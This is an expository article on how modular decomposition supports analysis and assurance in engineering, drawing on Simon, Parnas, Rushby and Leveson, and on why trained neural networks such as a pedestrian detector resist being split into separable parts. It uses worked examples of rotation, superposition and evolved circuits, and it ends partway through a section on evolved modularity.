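# Dividing neural networks into analysable parts: why modular design works in engineering and why trained networks resist it

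## How dividing a design makes it analysable

Decomposition means dividing a system into parts, and those parts into smaller ones, so that people can study each piece separately. Engineers have handled complexity this way for centuries. A team designing an aircraft treats propulsion, navigation and braking as separate problems, and a software company splits a large program into modules that different people write and test. Decomposition makes a design analysable, meaning that people or tools can examine it to work out what the system will do and why. When lives depend on the system, decomposition also supports assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system has a required property such as safety.

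Trained neural networks fit badly into this way of working. An engineer can put one inside a well-divided system, but the network itself is usually one large part whose insides nobody planned. How much this matters depends on how division helps in a conventional design, and under what conditions. Much of the thinking on both questions is decades old and came from people who studied organisations, computer programs and aircraft.

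### A braking system with a network inside it

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a paper on setting requirements for systems that contain machine learning, describes a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians using two parts. The pedestrian detector, a trained model, classifies camera images and gives each classification a confidence level. The braking controller, ordinary deterministic logic, applies the brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian within a preset safety threshold. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a working system of this kind, SMIRK, which runs in an industry-grade driving simulator. Its developers published its code and the detector's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the detector is acceptably safe for a stated use.

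SMIRK's detector is a YOLO ("You Only Look Once") network, a common design for finding objects in images in real time. It divides the picture into a grid of cells. For each cell it predicts boxes that might enclose an object, a confidence score for each box, and a class such as "pedestrian". A clean-up step then discards redundant overlapping boxes.

Underneath, the network is a great deal of simple arithmetic. A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero:

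output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

With inputs of 0.5 and 1, weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.3, the output is 0.3. If the second weight is −2 instead, the sum falls to −0.7, so the output is zero. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the pixel values as input, later layers take the outputs of earlier ones, and the last produces the boxes and scores. The neurons' values, called the network's activations, differ from image to image, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A detector like this one typically has millions of weights.

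Training sets those weights automatically. In the simplest case, they start at random values, and a program feeds the network thousands of images with the pedestrians already marked. The program measures how far the output is from the marks and calculates, for every weight, whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have reduced the error. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that helps and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. The error depends only on the final output, and nothing in the basic procedure refers to parts inside the network.

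The finished detector is an embedded neural component, a trained network that does one job inside a larger engineered system. The controller is easy to inspect because a reviewer can read the rule, find the threshold and ask why it has that value. The detector has only weights, with no line of code that refers to pedestrians, so its makers have to argue for its safety mostly with evidence from outside the network. Although SMIRK handles a deliberately minimal set of driving conditions, Borg and colleagues needed 34 separate items of evidence for this one component.

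### Strong ties inside, weak ties between

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the classic account of why division works. Herbert Simon calls a system complex when it has many parts that interact in ways that make the behaviour of the whole hard to infer, even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction. He argues that many such systems can still be analysed because they are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each subsystem and weak, though not negligible, between subsystems.

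His example is a building. The outer walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose there are six cubicles in a row, two to a room. The table gives illustrative rates of heat flow between each pair of cubicles, per degree of temperature difference.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
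| A2 | 100 | – | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 2 | – | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | – | 2 | 0 |
| C1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | – | 100 |
| C2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |

The large entries lie in blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and everything outside the blocks is small or zero. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then on Simon's account each room settles to a single temperature within hours, while the rooms take days to even out with one another. With the numbers in the table and cubicles of equal heat capacity, a temperature difference within a room dies away about 200 times as fast as the slowest difference between rooms. Simon concluded more generally that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and that over a long period it depends on them only in an aggregate way, through something like their average temperature. After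 the first few hours, an analyst therefore needs only one temperature reading per room to describe the whole building.

Simon noted, however, that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, and fewer still if the interactions between blocks must be very weak. Even systems that mostly fit this description contain exceptions. In a table of flows between industries, for example, consumption links strongly to nearly everything else. The blocks also need not match the physical layout. Simon pointed out that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over great distances, so the blocks have to be identified by which parts interact rather than by which are close together.

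The paper's best-known passage describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. Customers often telephone, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again from single pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so he loses only the subassembly he is working on when he is interrupted. Simon estimated that if the chance of an interruption is 1% for each piece added, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora.

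Simon multiplied three ratios to get his figure. To finish a watch, Hora has to complete 111 assemblies and Tempus only one. Tempus loses about 100 pieces' worth of work at each interruption, and Hora loses about five. Tempus completes an assembly in only 44 of every million attempts, while Hora succeeds in nine of every ten, so Tempus needs roughly 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. The product, 1/111 × 20 × 20,000, is about 3,600, which Simon rounded up to 4,000.

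Simon's answer is about double the true ratio. He counted five placements for each of Hora's attempts, but most of those attempts run to completion and take all ten. The exact expected number of placements needed to complete an assembly of *n* pieces is ((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1)/*p*, where *p* is the chance of interruption at each placement. This gives about 2.3 million placements per watch for Tempus. Hora needs 10.6 per assembly, or about 1,170 per watch, so the true ratio is nearer 2,000. At one placement a second, Tempus would need about 27 days of nonstop work to finish a watch, and Hora about 20 minutes.

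Simon's argument still holds easily after the correction. But the exact formula shows more clearly than the parable that dividing the work adds steps, so it saves time only when something can go wrong partway. If the chance of interruption falls to one in a thousand, Hora's advantage shrinks to a factor of about 1.5. With no interruptions, he is slower than Tempus because he makes 1,110 placements instead of 1,000.

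Simon used the parable to argue that so many natural systems have parts within parts because those are the ones that had time to evolve. He was less sure about another explanation, that people notice such systems because they are the only ones people can understand. He warned that complex systems without this structure "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". A neural network with millions of jointly adjusted weights may be such a system.

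### Where to cut

A designer still has to decide where the boundaries should go. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas studied this choice using a small program that builds an index. The program reads lines of text, makes every version of each line that can be produced by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the versions in alphabetical order. Parnas compared two ways of dividing it. The first had a module for each processing step (input, shifting, sorting and output), and these modules worked directly on the same stored text. The second hid a design decision inside each module. For instance, only one module contained the details of how the lines were stored in memory, and the others could access the lines only through a few named operations.

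Both versions work and both have modules, but they differ in how many modules a change affects. Changing how characters are packed into memory means changing every module in the first version but only one in the second. Parnas called the principle behind the second version information hiding. The designer puts each decision that is likely to change behind an interface that will not change with it. An interface here is the set of defined points where a part exchanges information with the rest of the system.

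Two years later, *Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974) introduced vocabulary that programmers still use, including coupling, the degree to which a change in one module affects others. Coupling increases when a connection between modules is complicated, refers to another module's internals instead of the module by name, or carries instructions as well as data. Shared storage is especially bad because it couples every module that uses it, even unrelated ones. If *M* modules share *N* variables, changes and errors can travel along *N* × *M* × (*M* − 1) paths. With 25 shared variables, three modules have 150 such paths and ten have 2,250.

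Cohesion, which the paper also calls binding, concerns the inside of a module, where everything should serve a single function. Stevens and colleagues rank six grades, from coincidental binding at the bottom, where the statements in a module are unrelated, to functional binding at the top, as in a module that computes a square root. Modules copied from the boxes of a flowchart rank only second from the top because the steps of a procedure often do not match its functions, which agrees with Parnas's experience. To check a module's cohesion, Stevens and colleagues suggest writing one sentence that states what the module is for and examining that sentence closely.

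The paper's techniques are for designing modules at the outset. It warns that dividing an existing program is difficult, because the code overlaps and the pieces depend on each other in too many ways, and that doing so is a typical source of coincidental binding. People had written those programs in readable statements. Anyone who wants to divide a trained network also starts from a finished product, but has no such statements to go by.

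Boundaries in the wrong place can do harm. In airliners, the autopilot, the autothrottle and other functions traditionally each had their own computer. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) traces this division largely to historical accident. The autothrottle manages engine thrust and the autopilot manages pitch, yet a change in either affects the other, and no higher function coordinates them. In Simon's table, this interaction would be a large number outside the blocks. Rushby cites an engineer's report that on older aircraft the two systems constantly upset each other, especially in turbulence, until the ride became unacceptable. Manufacturers responded by adding more and more special modes, and Rushby connects the resulting confusion among pilots with fatal crashes.

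### How evidence adds up

In another of Simon's examples, a burglar is trying to open a safe that has ten dials with a hundred settings each. Trying combinations blindly would take fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500, because the burglar can find the setting of each dial separately.

The same arithmetic applies to testing. Suppose a system has ten parts, each of which can be in ten states. If no part's behaviour depends on the state of any other, 100 checks cover everything, which takes under two minutes at one check a second. If any combination of states might produce something new, full coverage takes ten billion (10¹⁰) checks, or 317 years at the same rate. If parts can affect one another, but only two at a time, there are 45 pairs with 100 joint states each, so 4,500 checks are enough,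 and they take an hour and a quarter.

The burglar's search is shorter only because each dial clicks at its correct setting. A safe that doesn't click also has ten separate dials, but nothing the burglar learns about one of them holds independently of the other nine. Most systems have pieces that are easy to see, but a piece reduces the work of checking only if it allows conclusions that stay true whatever the rest of the system does, or at least whatever it does within stated bounds.

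### Contracts and partitions

Engineers state those bounds in a contract, which specifies what a part guarantees if certain assumptions about its inputs hold. Contracts let them use compositional reasoning, which means deriving a property of the whole from properties established separately for the parts.

The braking system is a simple example, here with made-up but realistic numbers. The car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, towards a pedestrian who is standing still. The detector's contract guarantees that, in daylight and with a clean lens, it will report any pedestrian in the car's path before the gap shrinks to 20 metres. The controller's contract guarantees that, after such a report, the brakes will take hold within 0.3 seconds and then slow the car by 8 metres a second every second. The car covers 4.2 metres before the brakes take hold and 13.9² / (2 × 8) = 12.1 metres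 afterwards, so it stops after 16.3 metres, almost four metres short of the pedestrian. We can work this out without looking inside either part, and it remains true if a supplier replaces the controller with another that meets the same contract. Almost all the difficulty is in the detector's contract, because nobody can define "any pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and testing any number of images checks only a sample of cases, which can't prove the guarantee.

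Rushby's *Modular Certification* (2001) asks whether regulators could approve a piece of aircraft software once and then reuse the argument in many aircraft. Regulators at the time certified each aeroplane as a whole, and Rushby first found that they had some reason to. Interfaces describe normal operation, whereas certification is largely about what happens when things break, and a broken part may affect the rest of the aircraft in ways its interfaces don't describe. For example, Concorde's tyres normally interact with the rest of the aircraft through the load on the wheels and the heat they give off after retraction. But a disintegrating tyre can pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. Studying the tyres alone would not reveal this hazard, because it might not exist on another aircraft.

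Rushby concluded that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible, but he thought a narrower version could work for software that shares a computer, given suitable contracts and protection. Each component needs guarantees for normal conditions and weaker ones for abnormal conditions, and its neighbours must remain safe when only the weaker ones hold. A failure in one component must never cause a worse failure in the next, or the guarantees could fail one after another. He also cautioned that this kind of argument is circular, because each part is shown to be safe by assuming that the other behaves, and that it can be unsound if engineers handle it carelessly.

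For the car, this means that a detector with a blinded camera should output "no usable picture" rather than "no pedestrian", and that the controller needs a safe response both to that message and to receiving no message. To detect missing data, avionics programmers have the reader set a stored value to zero after reading it, so that the next time it reads the value it can tell whether new data has arrived. Requiring the receiver to acknowledge each message would increase the coupling, and Rushby argues against it because a sender that waits for an acknowledgement will wait forever if the receiver has failed.

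Such contracts rely on components affecting each other only through the channels the contracts specify. Components on separate computers meet this condition almost automatically, but those sharing a computer can interfere with each other. Rushby gives the example of the Phobos I spacecraft, which was lost when keyboard input overflowed its allotted memory into that of a critical flight-control function. Partitioning is the set of hardware and software mechanisms that prevent such interference. Spatial partitioning stops software in one partition from altering another's code, data or devices, usually with a hardware unit that checks every memory access. Temporal partitioning stops one partition from taking processor time or communication capacity that another relies on. Rushby's "Gold Standard" is that faults should be contained as well as if every partition had its own processor and dedicated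 lines.

Partitioning saves money as well as improving safety. Certifiers demand more evidence for more critical software, and partitioning allows each piece to be scrutinised according to how critical its own function is. Without partitions, a trivial function would need the same expensive scrutiny as a vital one, because a fault in it could bring the vital one down.

Partitioning does not prevent a faulty component from supplying wrong data or doing its own job badly. This limit matters for the car because a partition can stop the detector from overwriting the controller's memory, but it can't stop the detector from missing a child.

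### When every part works and the system fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a more basic objection. In her book *Engineering a Safer World*, she distinguishes accidents in which a component fails from those in which components that all meet their requirements interact in an unsafe way. Her standard example of the second kind is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft deployed its legs during the descent, the leg sensors produced spurious signals, as engineers expected such sensors to do. The programmers had been told that these signals meant touchdown, so the software shut down the engines while the lander was still 40 metres up, according to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018).

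The handbook lists the conditions under which analysing parts separately gives a correct picture of the whole. Components must operate independently and behave the same when examined alone as they do in place. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and it must be possible to examine interactions in pairs and then combine the results. Leveson and Thomas accept that older electromechanical systems came close enough to meeting these conditions, and that some properties of modern systems still do. Weight is an easy case because the weights of the parts add up. They argue that safety in software-heavy systems often does not meet the conditions.

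The car could break the conditions if hard braking tips the nose down and the pedestrian slides out of the top of the camera's view. The detector then correctly reports that the image contains nobody, and the controller correctly releases the brakes. The nose comes up and the pedestrian reappears, but the car has lost half a second that it needed. Both parts have met their specifications, and tests on stored images would never show the problem, because stored images do not change when the car brakes. Similarly, Borg and colleagues justify running SMIRK as a complete system in simulation on the grounds that many safety violations do not appear at the level of the network.

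One response is to start the analysis from the interactions, which can reveal hazards even when no component fails. Leveson's method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), treats safety as a problem of control. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps: define the losses and hazards, model which controllers act on what and with which feedback, identify unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios that could lead to them. For the car, "releases the brakes while a pedestrian is still ahead" is an unsafe control action, and a search for its causes has a fair chance of finding the dipping nose. A later edition of the slides (Thomas, 2024) traces the lander's crash in the same way, from a command to disable the thrusters back to a false touchdown signal.

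The handbook reports that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that traditional methods found and many more, at lower cost. This strong claim deserves some caution because it comes from the people who developed the method, and the support they cite is a set of workshop presentations. The individual cases are more convincing. In one, rental cars had an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the device in cars on board, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks arrived.

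Another response is to remove interactions from the design. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with tight coupling and unforeseeable interactions. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think this is too pessimistic because Perrow considered only redundancy as a remedy, and redundancy adds parts and therefore interactions. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown. Designers can also decouple the parts of a system. The paper argues that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the airspace into sectors that do not interact, limited and controlled handovers between sectors, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes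 in time.

That is also decomposition, which suggests that Leveson and Rushby disagree less than they first seem to. The lander's designers had defined an interface between the legs and the software and specified what the signal crossing it meant, but that meaning was wrong while the legs were deploying. A contract covers only what somebody thought to write into it, which is a reason to look for missing interactions before trusting the contracts and to test the assembled system afterwards. There is little reason to stop dividing systems into parts, since STPA also relies on a model of separate controllers and the links between them.

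### Four tests of a useful part

These arguments suggest four tests of whether a proposed part of a system, including part of a neural network, is useful for analysis. The tests were drawn up for this reference and don't come from a standard. First, the part has a defined interface, so an analyst knows every route by which the rest of the system can affect it. Second, someone can state its job, which gives analysts a specific claim to gather evidence for. Third, it stays stable when engineers rebuild or retrain the system; otherwise, what they learned about it doesn't carry over to the next version. Fourth, its properties combine with those of other parts to support conclusions about the whole, which reduces the checking needed. A part often passes a test only to some degree, as the two parts of the car show.

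| Test | Braking controller | Pedestrian detector, taken whole |
|---|---|---|
| Defined interface | Yes: detections in, brake command out | Yes: images in, boxes and scores out |
| A job that someone can state | Yes, as a rule with numbers | In words, but not in terms of pixels |
| Stability under rebuilding or retraining | Yes: the rule changes only if someone edits it | The interface survives retraining, but the errors may move to other images |
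| Properties that combine | Yes, given a contract for the detector | Only as far as the evidence for its contract reaches |

The detector is a usable part with a weak contract, but it is much less clear whether it contains useful parts of its own. Borg and colleagues describe three sections in a YOLO network: a backbone that extracts features from the image, a neck that helps the network cope with objects of different sizes, and a head that produces the boxes and class probabilities. The designers decided where each section ends and how many numbers it passes to the next, but training determined what those numbers stand for. The backbone can therefore nominally pass the first test and still fail the other three.

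## Theory: why training does not produce separable parts

Training lowers an error score, called the loss, that depends only on a network's output. Two detectors that give the same boxes and scores for every image therefore have the same loss, even if only one of them is built from separable parts. Parnas chose module boundaries to make later changes easier, and Rushby's partitions reduce the evidence that certifiers need. An ordinary loss has no term for either benefit, or for the narrow interfaces and separate jobs that help provide them.

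### Same outputs, different insides

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, illustrate this with a function simple enough to check by hand, y = |x|, whose graph is a V. Neurons that replace negative values with zero, known as ReLU neurons, can compute it as

k × (max(0, x) + max(0, −x)), with k = 1.

Another network could compute a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x), with a and b both equal to 1. Its outputs match the first network's for every x, so measuring the error can't distinguish the two. In the first network, a single weight sets the slope of both arms, so an engineer can make the V steeper by changing one number. In the second, each arm has its own weight, and changing only a makes the V lopsided. Lehman and Stanley write that most ReLU networks trained from scratch on this function do not reach the unified form, and do not continue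 the V in any systematic way outside the training interval. They add that data between −1 and 1 fit a repeating triangle wave just as well as a single V, so the error doesn't determine which regularity the network should capture.

A task that divides cleanly is not enough to produce a network that does. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks on four unrelated jobs at once. Each of the four outputs was a different nonlinear function of just one of the four inputs, so four separate channels would have solved the problem. Ordinary training produced no such channels. Many more solutions mix the inputs in the early layers and unmix them later, and Qian and colleagues describe the modular ones as a vanishing part of the space of solutions. (Channels did appear when they added noise that grew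 with each neuron's activity, one of several pressures toward modules that a later section covers.)

### Two signals rotated by 45 degrees

The smallest example of mixing needs only two neurons. Suppose that two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, enter a network whose first job is to report s₁ and whose second is to report s₂. The obvious network gives each signal its own neuron. An alternative rotates the pair by 45 degrees on the way in,

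n₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and n₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2,

and rotates it back on the way out:

output 1 = (n₂ + n₁)/√2 and output 2 = (n₂ − n₁)/√2.

If s₁ is 3 and s₂ is 1, the neurons hold 1.41 and 2.83, and the outputs are correctly 3 and 1. Both networks give the correct outputs for every input.

Suppose an experimenter ablates a neuron in the rotated network, which means setting it to zero. Without n₁, both outputs become 2, and without n₂, they become 1 and −1. Either ablation damages both jobs, equally on average if the signals have zero mean and equal variance. In the network with one signal per neuron, ablating a neuron would have destroyed one job and left the other intact. The experimenter might reasonably conclude that the rotated network has no separate parts.

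That conclusion would be wrong. The direction in which n₁ and n₂ rise together carries only s₁, and the direction in which one rises as the other falls carries only s₂. To remove s₁ alone, the experimenter subtracts the average of the two neurons from each of them. The neurons then hold −0.71 and 0.71, and the outputs are 0 and 1, so the second job is unaffected. Researchers call a set of such directions a subspace. Here two one-dimensional subspaces separate the jobs exactly, although no choice of neurons does.

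Larger networks have the same freedom. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) gives the general rule for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function between them. Applying any invertible change of coordinates to the weights leading into a layer leaves the loss exactly the same, provided that the weights leading out of the layer undo the change. This includes stretches and shears as well as rotations.

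Engineers often add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which rules out most stretches and shears but allows every rotation. In the example, the obvious network's incoming weights are two ones and two zeros, and the rotated network's are four weights of size 0.71. The squares add up to 2 in both cases. Qian and colleagues give this symmetry as the reason why the standard penalty doesn't favour modules, since mixing the channels doesn't increase it. A penalty on the number of connections would be lower for the obvious network, which uses two incoming connections, than for the rotated one, which uses four.

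Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees leave each neuron with a single signal, so a search that is equally likely to stop at any angle will almost never stop at one of them. Retraining the network will probably produce a different angle. The signals would still be separable, but the directions an analyst found in the first network would be wrong for the second. Such a part fails the stability test unless the analyst finds the directions again.

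### Why a nonlinearity complicates the picture

Unlike real networks, the two-neuron network has no nonlinear function. Suppose that the signals are never negative and that each neuron now replaces negative values with zero. The network with one signal per neuron still works, but the rotated one fails whenever s₂ exceeds s₁. With s₁ at 1 and s₂ at 3, n₁ should be −1.41 but comes out as 0, so both outputs are 2 instead of 1 and 3. A designer could fix this by adding a constant to n₁ to keep it positive and subtracting it afterwards. The nonlinearity therefore makes some angles harder to implement than others, but all of them remain possible.

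*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a layer as having a privileged basis, meaning that the activation function singles out the neurons' own axes. This makes features of the input more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports this explanation with an experiment that applied tanh, an S-shaped function, along axes other than the neurons' own. After training, the activations clustered around those axes. Alignment with neurons therefore depends on where designers apply the function and is not inherent to learning. Designers can remove the preference for the neurons' axes by using functions that treat all directions alike, such as those defined in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026).

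In many modern networks, each layer adds its result to its input through a residual connection. According to *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a nonlinearity in such a network removes the freedom to rotate each layer separately and ties all the layers to one set of coordinates. The only remaining freedom is to change coordinates for the whole stack at once, and the first and last stages absorb that change.

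Whether the energy used by a repairing constant is enough to separate two signals depends on the data. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact condition for separation in a simple linear network. The network must reproduce its inputs, keep its activities non-negative and use as little energy as possible, where energy means the squared size of the activities and weights. The paper compares one neuron that carries s₁ + s₂ with a pair that carries the signals separately. Each neuron needs a constant just large enough to keep its activity from going negative. For uncorrelated signals with zero mean, mixing saves energy when the square of the mixed neuron's constant is less than the sum of the squares of the two separate constants.

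Two small datasets illustrate this. In the first, each signal is either −1 or 1, and all four combinations occur. The lowest sum is −2, so the mixed neuron needs a constant of 2, whose square is 4. The separate neurons need constants of 1 each, and their squares add up to only 2, so training favours separation. In the second dataset, only one signal is active at a time, and the pairs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The lowest sum is now −1, so the mixed neuron needs a constant of just 1, whose square is 1. The squares for the separate neurons still add up to 2, so training favours mixing. The signals are uncorrelated in both datasets, but their extremes coincide only in the first.

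Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best solution from separate neurons to mixed ones. They then trained nonlinear networks to report which region of a picture contained a lit pixel and its position within that region. When the two answers varied independently, separate neurons carried them only with the energy and non-negativity constraints. Mixing rose sharply when the researchers left out the combinations where both answers took extreme values. An engineer who wants to know whether a detector keeps "pedestrian" separate from "darkness" would need to know, among other things, whether the training images include the extremes of both together. The theorem covers only the linear case, though, and a production detector is highly nonlinear.

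### Three features in two dimensions

So far the network has had as many neurons as signals. But a detector that has to recognise faces, prams, wheelchairs, reflections and thousands of other things may not have a neuron for each. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

Take three features and two neurons, and point the features' directions 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoke wheel:

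w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The overlap between any two directions is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5. To store a set of features, the network adds up the directions of those that are present. To read a feature back, it measures how far the result points in that feature's direction and replaces negative values with zero. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the raw readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negatives to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which matches the original values exactly. The same is true when either of the other features is present alone.

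It breaks down when features occur together. With two present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. With all three, the directions cancel and every reading is zero. Sharing is therefore worthwhile only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Suppose each is present independently with probability p and has a value of 1 when it is. The expected squared error of the triangle is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3,

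where the first term covers pairs and the second covers all three together. The alternative is to give two features a neuron each, without any error, and ignore the third. The best constant guess for the ignored feature is p, which leaves an error of p(1 − p). The triangle wins whenever p is below one third. At 1% its error is about 0.00015 against 0.0099, some 65 times smaller. At 50% it loses, by 0.56 to 0.25.

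Nonlinearity is essential here because a purely linear network would keep the unwanted readings of −0.5. Elhage and colleagues explain that in a linear network, representing more features than there are dimensions never helps. They split the loss into a benefit from each represented feature and a penalty for interference between features. When a single feature is active, the ReLU removes the penalty for negative interference, which makes directions that point away from each other useful.

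"Toy Models of Superposition" describes experiments in which small networks were trained to compress artificial features and recover them. Given five features of differing importance and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important when all the features were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The paper's exact calculation for three features in two dimensions leaves out the triangle, but triangles were among the shapes that appeared in larger trained models. High-dimensional spaces have far more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

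Unlike the rotated pair, the triangle's three features cannot be separated exactly. Their directions add up to zero, so w₁ equals −(w₂ + w₃), and any linear operation that leaves the second and third features untouched must also leave the first untouched. Deleting the direction w₁ removes the first feature completely, but it also lowers the readings of the other two from 1 to 0.75. How much that matters depends on what the later layers do with those readings. An approximate separation may be good enough to learn from but too weak for a contract that has to hold on every input.

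It is less certain how far this describes real networks. Elhage and colleagues chose the features in their toy models and wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) compares the toy model to biology's model organisms and points out that the model assumes each feature is a straight-line direction. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things also isn't proof of superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that such neurons can also arise by accident, from noise or from the penalties used in training, even when there are enough dimensions for every feature.

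### Distributed, superposed or inseparable

Distributed coding, superposition and a lack of functional modularity are different properties, though people often treat them as one. Distributed coding means that many neurons together represent a feature. Superposition means that there are more features than dimensions. A lack of functional modularity means that nobody can disrupt one computation while sparing another. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) separate these ideas in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* and point out that a rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron and leave them just as independent.

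Four small arrangements show that an arrangement can have some of the properties without the others. In the last, a pedestrian alarm and a cyclist alarm both depend on a single neuron that detects people.

| Arrangement | Distributed? | Superposition? | Can the jobs be separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two signals rotated by 45 degrees | Yes | No | Yes, by direction |
| Triangle, with each feature serving its own job | Yes | Yes | Only approximately |
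| Two triangles on separate pairs of neurons, one triangle per job | Yes | Yes | Yes, by neuron |
| One "person" neuron serving two alarms | No | No | Not at that neuron |

The "person" neuron would be the easiest of all to understand, yet deleting it would silence both alarms. A programmer would call it a shared module and consider it good design. Two jobs can therefore be hard to separate because they sensibly reuse the same part, as well as because their workings are mixed together. Easy-to-understand neurons don't show that the jobs are independent.

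Saha and colleagues look for separation at three levels. At the unit level, each job has its own neurons. At the orthogonal level, a rotation reveals separate subspaces, as in the two-neuron example. The linear level also allows limited stretching and shearing. If two signals lie along directions 60 degrees apart, for instance, a shear can put them on perpendicular axes, but a rotation can't because it preserves angles. At each level, they test for a double dissociation, meaning that deleting either part harms only the job that part does.

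### What evolved designs suggest

Mathematics shows that many arrangements can earn the same score, but not which of them a search will find. Researchers have studied that question with artificial evolution, in which a program makes random changes to a population of designs and keeps those that score well. Ordinary training adjusts weights gradually instead, but both methods usually optimize only for performance.

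Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a real microchip (*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, 1997). He used a corner of the chip with 100 reconfigurable logic cells, each able to connect to its four neighbours. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any outside components. This is hard because a cell responds within nanoseconds, about five orders of magnitude faster than the tones vary. The algorithm tested 50 circuits per generation on the chip itself and scored each by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

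Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered by holding as many as possible at constant values without changing the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 remained, connected by many feedback loops. Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed their values. He suspected they influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked over the 10-degree range of temperatures present during its evolution, but made errors outside it. When he moved the design to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

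This circuit does badly on the four tests. Its cells affect each other by routes that no wiring diagram shows, and the circuit's behaviour depends on its location. Thompson found the lack of modules unsurprising because nothing in the method favoured them. He wrote that human designers divide a system and restrict the interactions because they could not otherwise work out what it will do, whereas evolution only requires testing the circuit and measuring the result. An ordinary software network has no such hidden physical routes, since every influence passes through weights and activations that anyone can read. The comparison with training rests instead on Thompson's finding that a search can succeed without producing parts that a person could describe.

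In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon studied what makes modules evolve by repeatedly changing the goal. In one task, a simulated logic circuit had to determine whether two inputs differed from each other *and* whether another two did. Every 20 generations the goal switched between *and* and *or*, so the subproblems stayed the same while their combination changed. In another task, a small neural network with an eight-pixel "retina" had to say whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and right halves or, after a switch, on either half. The networks that evolved under changing goals were modular and adapted faster than the non-modular ones that evolved under a fixed goal. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) later reused the retina task.

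The two-neuron example suggests why. Suppose the goal alternates between s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂. If each signal has its own neuron, switching goals requires only one outgoing weight to change sign. In the rotated network, the first goal needs only n₂ and the second only n₁, so two weights have to change together, which random mutation rarely achieves. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later examined the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model suggests why changing goals can greatly speed up evolution.

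Clune and colleagues instead kept the goal fixed. They ran 50 trials of 25,000 generations in which selection depended only on accuracy on the retina task, and 50 more in which it also favoured shorter total wiring. They scored modularity with Q, a standard measure that finds the best division of a network into groups and compares the number of connections inside the groups with the number expected by chance.

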